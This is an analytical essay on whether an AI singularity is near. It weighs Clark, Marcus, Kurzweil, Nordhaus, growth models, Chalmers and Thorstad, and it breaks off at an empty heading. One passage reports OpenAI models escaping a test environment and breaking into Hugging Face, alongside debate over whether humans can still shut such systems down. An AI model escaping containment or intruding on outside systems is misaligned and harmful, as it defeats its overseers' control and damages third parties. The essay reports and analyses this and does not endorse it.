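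Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case for a singularity in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as AI drastically speeding up science and technology as a whole, so that people struggle to keep up. His evidence includes proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also says Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

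Clark gives some reason to expect a singularity as he defines it, but not to think that one has begun. He describes his evidence as the "first signs" that AI may be capable of frontier science, and he says that science as a whole will speed up "in the coming years". He also quotes Vinge, whose singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence to be driving progress, a condition that Clark's definition leaves out.

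*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes a loose sense of the term, in which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. The claims are easiest to defend in this sense, and many people surely feel this way about AI. But no doctor could read all the new medical research in 1990 either, so this sense needs some measure of how far behind people are falling.

### The replies

Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that the executives never defined the word, then tests their claims against several definitions. He says people have not merged with machines and can still look ahead into the future. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he lists ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and says the systems of the time could manage at most two. He wrote this before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the count may be out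 of date, but Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at everything. Marcus also argues that companies would not be rehiring staff if the singularity had arrived. This evidence is weaker, because companies may rehire for many reasons, and an intelligence explosion could begin inside a laboratory while the job market looked normal.

His most disputed point is about control. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, took this as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus replies that people at OpenAI had started the test with the usual safeguards off and can still shut the systems down. He adds that mainly greed stops them from doing so. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, described a similar problem in a statement that more than 1,100 researchers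 signed, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If both men are right, people can stop any particular machine but may be unable to stop the race to build better ones. That is a serious loss of control, but arms races had the same problem long before AI. According to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, Clark himself said in Bangkok that AI was still under human control.

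The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that people would notice crossing into a singularity. In comments reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where everything seems normal to a traveller who has just passed the point of no return. Physicists can still calculate where that point is, and Bostrom makes a similar kind of assessment of AI. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that today's systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as they work. He likens using them to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

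Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reject the idea of machines catching up with people. The two University of Sydney professors say there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They think people see a mind in these systems because the systems talk as people do, and they blame the Hugging Face break-in on bad security at OpenAI. The ladder argument is a good reply to the claim that machines have overtaken humanity in general, but it is weaker against Good's argument, which requires machines to surpass people only at designing AI.

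### Observable criteria

The test for accelerating change is whether doubling times shrink over several doublings, on a scale that observers chose in advance. For Clark's version, research productivity is a good quantity to watch. He says it has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers has grown, so his singularity should reverse that fall across many sciences, not only in software. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reported in November that the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as they were a year earlier. That is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only one company's models and a single change of pace.

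To test for a prediction horizon, forecasters could publish probabilities for events one, five and ten years ahead, and researchers could later check how far ahead the forecasts beat simple guesses based on past frequencies. If that distance kept shrinking across many subjects, a horizon would be getting closer. Showing that it was Vinge's horizon would also require evidence that superhuman minds were the cause, because wars and financial crises make forecasts less accurate too.

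Yudkowsky's chain reaction suggests two conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI would have to develop its successors without waiting for people to supply the ideas or judge the results, and each round of improvement would have to lead to a larger one, or an equal one in less time. The visible signs would also depend on what the AI was improving. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better software, those that also need better chip technology, and those that need better chip production as well. In the first case, models would improve faster and faster even if the supply of chips stayed the same, and people outside the laboratory might see very little until a new model came out. An explosion that depended on chip production would be much harder to miss because it would require building factories.

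In a speed explosion, the world's total computing power would double in less and less time, whether or not the machines were getting smarter. The clearest sign of a loss of control would be people trying and failing to shut down an AI system.

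## Whether growth in computing leads to a singularity

Kurzweil's route to a singularity starts from the falling price of computing. The argument has four steps:

1. Computing improves exponentially.
2. When one computing technology stalls, another takes over, so the improvement continues.
3. The improvement spreads from computing to technology in general.
4. The economy and human life therefore speed up without limit.

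More than a century of data supports the early steps of the argument. The later steps are claims about economics, and they are much harder to defend because the price of computing can fall by a factor of a million without making anyone richer by the same factor.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, but this did not worry him because a new technology had replaced each earlier one.

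He also found that the growth was faster than exponential. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He explained this with two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, and as computing becomes more useful for the money, people invest more in improving it. The second loop makes the growth rate itself grow, which he called "double" exponential growth.

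Kurzweil's later figures don't show that extra acceleration. His estimate for 2005 to 2024 implies that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every seventeen months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a still slower rate for the hardware that runs AI, with prices halving roughly every two and a half years. The figures cover different machines and different kinds of calculation, so the comparison is rough. But the first step of the argument needs only ordinary exponential growth, and Kurzweil has been right about that for a long time.

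The second step is harder to judge. Much of the recent gain came from chips that do many calculations in parallel, such as graphics processors. These are still integrated circuits, so the trend has continued without the change in technology that Kurzweil's law predicts.

### Curves that level off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-shaped curve for an exponential one. The standard S-curve is the logistic, which adds a ceiling M to the equation for exponential growth:

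dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M)

When x is 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and nobody could detect the difference in real data. At 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate, and at half the ceiling it grows at half of it. A technology at 1% of its ceiling therefore looks exponential, although it is fewer than seven doublings from the ceiling. Kurzweil's lily pads also have a ceiling, because they have to stop spreading once they cover the lake.

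Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he applies his law to the whole chain of technologies, in which a new curve begins as the old one flattens. Modis replies that the chain itself can be part of a larger S-curve. In aviation, the chain ended. Jet engines took over when propellers reached their limits, but nothing has replaced jets, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Five computing technologies in a row are decent evidence for expecting a sixth, but they don't guarantee one, let alone an endless series.

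Another objection, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is that an exponential curve has no "knee", the point where Kurzweil thinks growth turns explosive. Any graph of exponential growth seems to bend upwards near its right-hand edge, but extending the graph by ten years moves the bend. Kurzweil accepts the mathematics but replies that the effects of growth still differ at different points on the curve. The public hardly noticed when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, but growth from 20 million to 80 million a decade later was conspicuous.

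That seems right about public attention, but it means the date of the knee depends on when people notice the growth, and so on what they care about. Nothing in the growth of computing changes on that date. A singularity that began at the knee would therefore be hard to distinguish from a technology becoming popular.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil uses lists of major events to show that all technology accelerates, not just computing. Early steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, humanlike species developed over millions, and tools such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a major technical change took only a century or two, and by 2001, he thought, only a few years.

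Critics including the biologist PZ Myers object that this pattern depends on who chooses the events. People remember more of the recent past and think it more important. If somebody lists one event from about ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from 100 million and so on, down to ten years ago, each gap will be a tenth as long as the one before, and the list will show acceleration towards the present. A historian in 1900 who favoured recent events in the same way would have found acceleration towards 1900.

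In his 2005 book, Kurzweil replied with fifteen lists by different compilers, which all showed the same trend. This addresses the charge that he picked the events himself, but it doesn't remove the bias, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same time.

Forecasts are a better test because nobody can choose the events in advance. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that the next 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate. He also estimated that the twentieth century had brought about 25 years of progress at that rate. Together, the claims imply about four times as much technological change between 2001 and 2026 as in the whole twentieth century. The later period brought smartphones, gene editing and language models, while the twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons, space travel, the computer and electricity in most homes of the rich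 world. Progress has no agreed unit, so Kurzweil can't be proved wrong, but a ratio of four to one in favour of the recent period is very hard to believe.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect progress to slow. A singularity would require software as capable as a human mind as well as faster hardware, and they thought that writing such software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that this kind of science gets harder as it advances, because each discovery reveals more detail and researchers need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. They called this the "complexity brake".

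Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He cited a standard planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complicated, because the genome that specifies it compresses to tens of millions of bytes. Finally, he thought Allen was looking at individual projects, which are unpredictable. The trend combines the results of many projects, so he thought it was predictable, much as the pressure of a gas is steady although its molecules move at random.

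Allen and Greaves were wrong that we would need to understand the brain first. Developers built language models by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and they still only partly understand how the models work. But the slowdown that Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake" is real, and economists have measured it in semiconductors, the industry Kurzweil's argument relies on most.

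In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth in the density of computer chips with the research effort behind it. Density kept doubling about every two years, but the effort needed for each doubling rose to more than 18 times its level in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore had to double roughly every ten years to sustain the trend. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity halved about every thirteen years in the US economy as a whole.

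Kurzweil could say that his law already covers this, since in his second feedback loop people put more resources into computing as it becomes more valuable. This fairly describes the past fifty years. But it means the smooth curve resulted from an enormous increase in effort, and the number of people who can design chips cannot keep doubling forever. The trend must eventually slow unless machines take over much of the research. Growth in computing would then depend on AI that can do research, so the trend alone could not show that computing leads to a singularity.

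### The trends up to 2026

AI systems have improved much faster than the hardware they run on. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index to compare old and new models. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra a score of 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Since then the pace has stayed roughly the same.

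The index therefore shows one change of speed and then a fairly straight line. Hutter's warning about scales applies here, because nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 167 is larger or smaller in practice than an equal step lower on the index. A straight line could accompany either explosive or modest effects in the world.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for cyber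 tasks, using a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

This is the best evidence for acceleration in the strict sense, because the doubling time itself has shrunk. Showing that it keeps shrinking would take several more doublings, which METR's tests may be unable to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tests would struggle to show whether the horizon was now doubling every month or had stopped growing.

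Both trends reflect more than the price of computing. Companies have bought far more chips as well as better ones, and their software has improved. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that algorithms double in efficiency every nine to sixteen months, although the margins of error are wide. Spending cannot grow faster than the economy for long, so part of the recent pace is temporary unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

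### How easily computing can replace other things

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a simple reason to doubt that cheap computing makes everything accelerate. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones points out that desktop computer users now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

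The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A shop that advertises by post can switch almost entirely to email when email gets cheap, so the elasticity between the two is high. A hospital short of nurses gains much less from another thousand computers, so the elasticity between computers and nurses is low.

Economists often write this with a standard formula. With two equally weighted inputs, computing (C) and labour (L), output is

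Y = (½C^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. Here is what happens when computing increases and labour stays the same:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output when computing rises 100-fold | Output with unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30 | unlimited |
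| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold gain in computing does not quite double output, and further gains add almost nothing. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, but its share of their costs rises only if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, that share falls and most of the spending goes to labour. Exponential growth in computing can therefore make output explode or barely grow, depending on the elasticity, which has little to do with computers themselves.

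### Nordhaus's singularity tests

The economist William Nordhaus built a model around this number and tested it on US data. The model and results described here are from *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), later published as Nordhaus (2021). He counts economic growth above 20% a year as a singularity, a much lower threshold than infinity.

The economy in his model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. Labour grows slowly or stays constant, information capital improves at a steady rate h, and people invest a fixed share s of output. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital's share of income shrinks towards zero, and growth in output per person eventually stops. If it is above 1, information capital's share rises towards 100%, and growth approaches

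growth rate = h + s × (Y/K)

where Y/K is output per unit of information capital. Since that capital keeps improving, Y/K also rises at the rate h, so growth speeds up even though innovation does not. Suppose, for example, that h is 10% and s × (Y/K) starts at 8%. Growth is 18% at first, 26% after about seven years, 42% after fourteen and 74% after twenty-one. It has no upper limit in the model, but output remains finite at every date.

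Nordhaus also simulated the approach to that state. He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth was "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages rose too, by 200% a year in year 80, because labour received a tiny share of an enormous output. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

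Before testing this model, Nordhaus checked whether consumers respond to falling prices by spending a larger share of their money on fast-improving goods. If they do, average growth should rise. Otherwise spending shifts towards things that improve slowly, such as haircuts and live music, which economists call the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories between 1929 and 2012 and found the Baumol effect, though it had slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1% a year. Even the opposite pattern could not have caused a singularity, because average growth can never exceed growth in the fastest sector.

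He then ran six tests on production:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, with data too weak to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital taking a rising share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
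| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Rising, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Hidden gains from information technology appearing in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test deals with a common explanation for poor productivity figures. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agreed that the statistics underestimate some improvements, such as those in mobile phones. But if they were missing great gains in the computers that other industries buy, those industries should appear to produce much more from the same measured inputs, and they don't.

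For the tests with positive results, Nordhaus extended the trend to estimate when it would reach a critical level. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. At the rate of increase he measured, the United States would reach that point around 2100, give or take twenty years. The introduction to the published article, reprinted in climateerinvest's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls his negative verdict tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

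These results are strong evidence against the simple version of Kurzweil's argument. Computing had improved exponentially for seventy years, yet productivity growth was lower at the end of that period than in the middle. If such improvement were enough to make the economy accelerate, some sign of it should have appeared.

Nordhaus's tests are much weaker evidence about what happens next. His data stop around 2015, before anyone had built a large language model, and he projects past trends forward in a straight line, though a singularity would break those trends. He also tests for a slow accumulation of capital, so he could miss the early stages of an intelligence explosion inside one laboratory.

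Nordhaus also saw that the elasticity measured over past decades describes machines that helped workers, and that it could change greatly once machines replaced them. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. Workers have also stayed useful because people keep inventing new tasks for themselves as machines take over old ones. Nordhaus thought superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than people invent them.

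### Weak links

Newer models deal with this by looking at separate tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, is an influential example. In its model, machines can replace people completely within a task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. A perfect diagnosis does not help a patient if nobody is available to operate. As machines do more tasks at ever lower cost, growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. The paper shows that nearly complete automation could still leave growth modest, while full automation of both production and research could make growth explosive.

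Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. They call the tasks "weak links" because, as in a chain, the weakest one limits the whole. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight. If those tasks currently account for a share s of the economy, output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

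times its old level. Software makes up about 2% of US output. Unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. They also consider automating half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy, to represent everything a remote worker could do at a computer. With infinite productivity on those tasks, output rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5 and to more than three times its old level at 0.75.

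Their historical analysis is more favourable to automation. They estimate that if US firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. So most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. This fits Bloom's and Nordhaus's findings quite well. Making a computer a thousand times faster at a task it already does cheaply adds little, and the next big gain comes when it can do something new.

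Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future depend heavily on how fast machines improve and whether people keep any tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, and the share of tasks done by people shrinks but never reaches zero, growth is only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry and eventually takes over every task, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They say people will probably keep some tasks for decades, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten.

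There are good reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. The draft is marked preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call "heroic". When they halve ChatGPT's figures, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business falls at the low end from 3.6 percentage points of growth a year to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past economic growth at around half, so the size of that contribution seems to depend a good deal on how they measure it.

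Some critics also think the forecasts start from the wrong kind of AI. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040 even in the fastest scenario, and expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists, who write of output being 4% higher by 2040, and AI executives, who expect far more. That seems right, since people who imagine AI as an artificial worker will expect it to take over the many weak links that would remain if it were only a better tool.

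### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give the most careful version of the optimists' case. They define explosive growth as world output rising to at least 30% above its previous peak within a year, about ten times the normal rate. They think there is about an even chance that widespread automation will cause it by 2100. Their three arguments all assume AI that can do most or all of what workers do.

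The most ambitious argument, in Davidson's (2021) *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, begins with the observation that growth in world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years, even though growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for the past 150. A common explanation is that more output used to support more people, who had more ideas, which led to more output. This feedback stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can build more artificial workers whenever it has more to spend.

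Whether the restored loop accelerates depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Bloom's estimates for the US economy imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Suppose an economy doubles its machines, buildings, AI workers and research. If doubling the physical inputs doubles output, the better technology adds another quarter, so output reaches two and a half times its original level. Each round leaves more to invest than the last, so growth is hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the loop still accelerates if doubling the physical inputs raises output by only about 60%. Bloom's study, which shows chip research getting harder, therefore also supports a growth explosion, provided that AI can replace researchers and nearly all other workers.

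Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining arguments don't need that loop. In one, all but 10% of tasks are automated. At an elasticity of 0.5, they find that output could rise a hundredfold, which would count as explosive if it happened in less than about eighteen years. This appears to contradict Jones and Tonetti, whose formula gives only a tenfold rise for the same automation and elasticity.

The two results differ mainly because they treat displaced workers differently. Jones and Tonetti's quick calculation leaves everyone in their current tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu move all the people and resources freed by automation into the remaining tasks, which then have ten times as much labour. Such a shift is reasonable over decades but unrealistic over a few years, since lawyers cannot quickly retrain as electricians. The results also depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Jones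 and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output rises about 27-fold with the extra workers and less than threefold without them. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. That range may be too high, because such studies can include the effect of automating new tasks. How easily one task replaces another is a separate quantity that nobody has measured well.

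Physical limits might also constrain growth. Investment cannot create more land, and new power stations take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth, but complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. Nordhaus was fairly unconcerned about the energy needed for computing. He estimated that the energy needed for a calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. The energy needed to produce houses and food has not fallen at a similar rate.

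The other argument depends most directly on the price of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023, assuming the brain does 10^15 calculations a second. At that price, a country that saved and invested about a fifth of its income, as many rich countries have, could expand its artificial workforce fast enough for its economy to grow more than 30% a year without any new technology. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. With prices halving every two and a half years, however, that cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

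In this calculation, Kurzweil's trend determines when artificial workers become cheap enough to build in huge numbers. But the $15,000 covers only the hardware, which adds no extra labour unless somebody has already written software that uses it as well as a brain does.

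## The argument from general AI to an intelligence explosion

In 1965, Good argued that if somebody built a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task, it would also surpass them at designing machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

If people build a machine that is better at design than they are, it can probably build something better than itself. This doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion would follow, because it doesn't show how much better the next machine would be, or whether that machine could build a successor that improves on it by as much.

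In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) tried to close the gap between general AI and an intelligence explosion. He split the argument into premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected.

### Chalmers's three premises

In Chalmers's terminology, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is superintelligence. He suggests that an AI++ should be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

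1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The conclusion is that AI++ will arrive before too long. Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to the conclusion and to every premise.

A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if any obstacle could count as a defeater, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

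His timescales are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, although he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. He could therefore be right even if nothing happens as suddenly as the word "explosion" suggests. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so Searle's objection to thinking machines doesn't apply.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. Several of his critics grant this premise and attack the later steps.

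### From AI to AI+

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at conceiving them would not produce geniuses. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain still has an ordinary mind. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers who had reached human level through machine learning could probably train the system for longer or find a better learning algorithm.

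Progress in language models has so far supported Chalmers on this point. Developers made them much better largely by enlarging the same basic design and training it on more data. An opponent could still object, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were near the top of the range of possible intelligence, or if people were just clever enough to build their equals but nothing smarter.

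*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against an intelligence explosion, two of which bear on this step. Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts the explosion even though he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies to all six arguments. Yampolskiy had made nearly the same arguments as Walsh in 2015, but he thinks a singularity is more likely than Walsh does.

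Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is that human intelligence is one point on a spectrum running from cockroaches through mice to people, and nothing suggests that passing it triggers runaway growth in intelligence. Defenders of the intelligence explosion reply that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh says this assumes what they need to prove, which is that people can design a machine good enough to start the process.

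Yampolskiy's answer uses the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can. He suggests that this makes human-level intelligence a real threshold. It seems a poor one, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also pass it. Chalmers could reply more simply that the human level matters because humans are currently the designers, so a machine has to do their job at least as well before it can take over from them.

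Walsh's "meta-intelligence" argument is better. He says that being good at a task differs from being able to improve one's ability to learn. Deep learning made computers much better at recognizing speech, but that skill did not help them improve deep learning. Similarly, people can get better at a particular task fairly easily but struggle to get better at learning in general, and average intelligence has risen only slowly over the past century.

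Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system would be better than people at everything, including AI research, but he concedes that this is probably the strongest of the six objections. It does not refute the second premise, because Chalmers has people extend the method at that stage, so the AI need not improve itself. The objection matters much more once the machines have to continue without people. Walsh's example of a speech recognizer, which could not edit its own code, is also dated, because language models can write machine-learning software. Whether they can find better learning algorithms is a separate question, which nobody can answer from the definition of superintelligence.

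### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers argues for the third premise by induction. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators. If it and each of its successors can build a system 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th system in the series will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original creators. His argument only requires the process to continue until it reaches superintelligence.

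All of this rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. He admits that this is the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he lists three "structural" obstacles that could make it fail:

- Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the human level.
- People may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, so that the process never takes off.
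- Returns may diminish, so that each gain is smaller than the one before.

Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously than any other objection. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, at least among humans. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

Walsh raises the same objection. AI researchers usually find easy improvements at the start and then get stuck, so a system might improve itself forever without passing a fixed ceiling.

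Yampolskiy points out that diminishing gains can still add up to infinity. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, although its terms keep shrinking. He is right about the mathematics, but the example does little to support his case, because the sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10^43 to pass 100. If intelligence grew like that, nobody would ever see a superintelligence. An explosion requires gains that stay large, or generations that come faster and faster.

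Walsh also argues that physical laws limit any machine, and that intelligence may have limits of its own, much as primates seem to have a limit on the size of their social groups. He adds that some problems get harder faster than computers improve. If a program has to check every combination of a set of items, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more items in the same time. No standard computer, however fast, can solve a problem that mathematicians have proved undecidable.

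Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter, and that a superintelligence could leave the impossible problems unsolved. These replies are enough to answer both arguments, since humans became far more powerful than chimpanzees without solving any undecidable problems. He also suggests, unnecessarily, that physical constants may be changing or that quantum computers avoid most of the difficulty, but quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems either.

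### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that intelligence is a coherent quantity and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will then go through a long period of accelerating growth and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

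Thorstad uses some arithmetic to show how demanding this hypothesis is. Growing at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In one model by Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like that need extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

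**Good ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He also cites Bloom and his colleagues, who measured falling productivity in chip research. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

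If nine-tenths of a program's work can be made instantaneous and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the program can run at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects something similar in AI research, where even one bottleneck could limit overall progress. The construction of chip factories and power stations is an obvious candidate.

His third reason is **physical constraints**. The best circuits already have transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and packing them more densely makes the circuits harder to cool.

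**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would believe. Thorstad also cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

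The last reason is weaker than it looks. Chess and Go players usually have Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A 400-point lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential gains in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a fair candidate, since the length of task that models can complete has doubled repeatedly since 2019. The time horizon might not measure intelligence well, but Elo ratings do not either.

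### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

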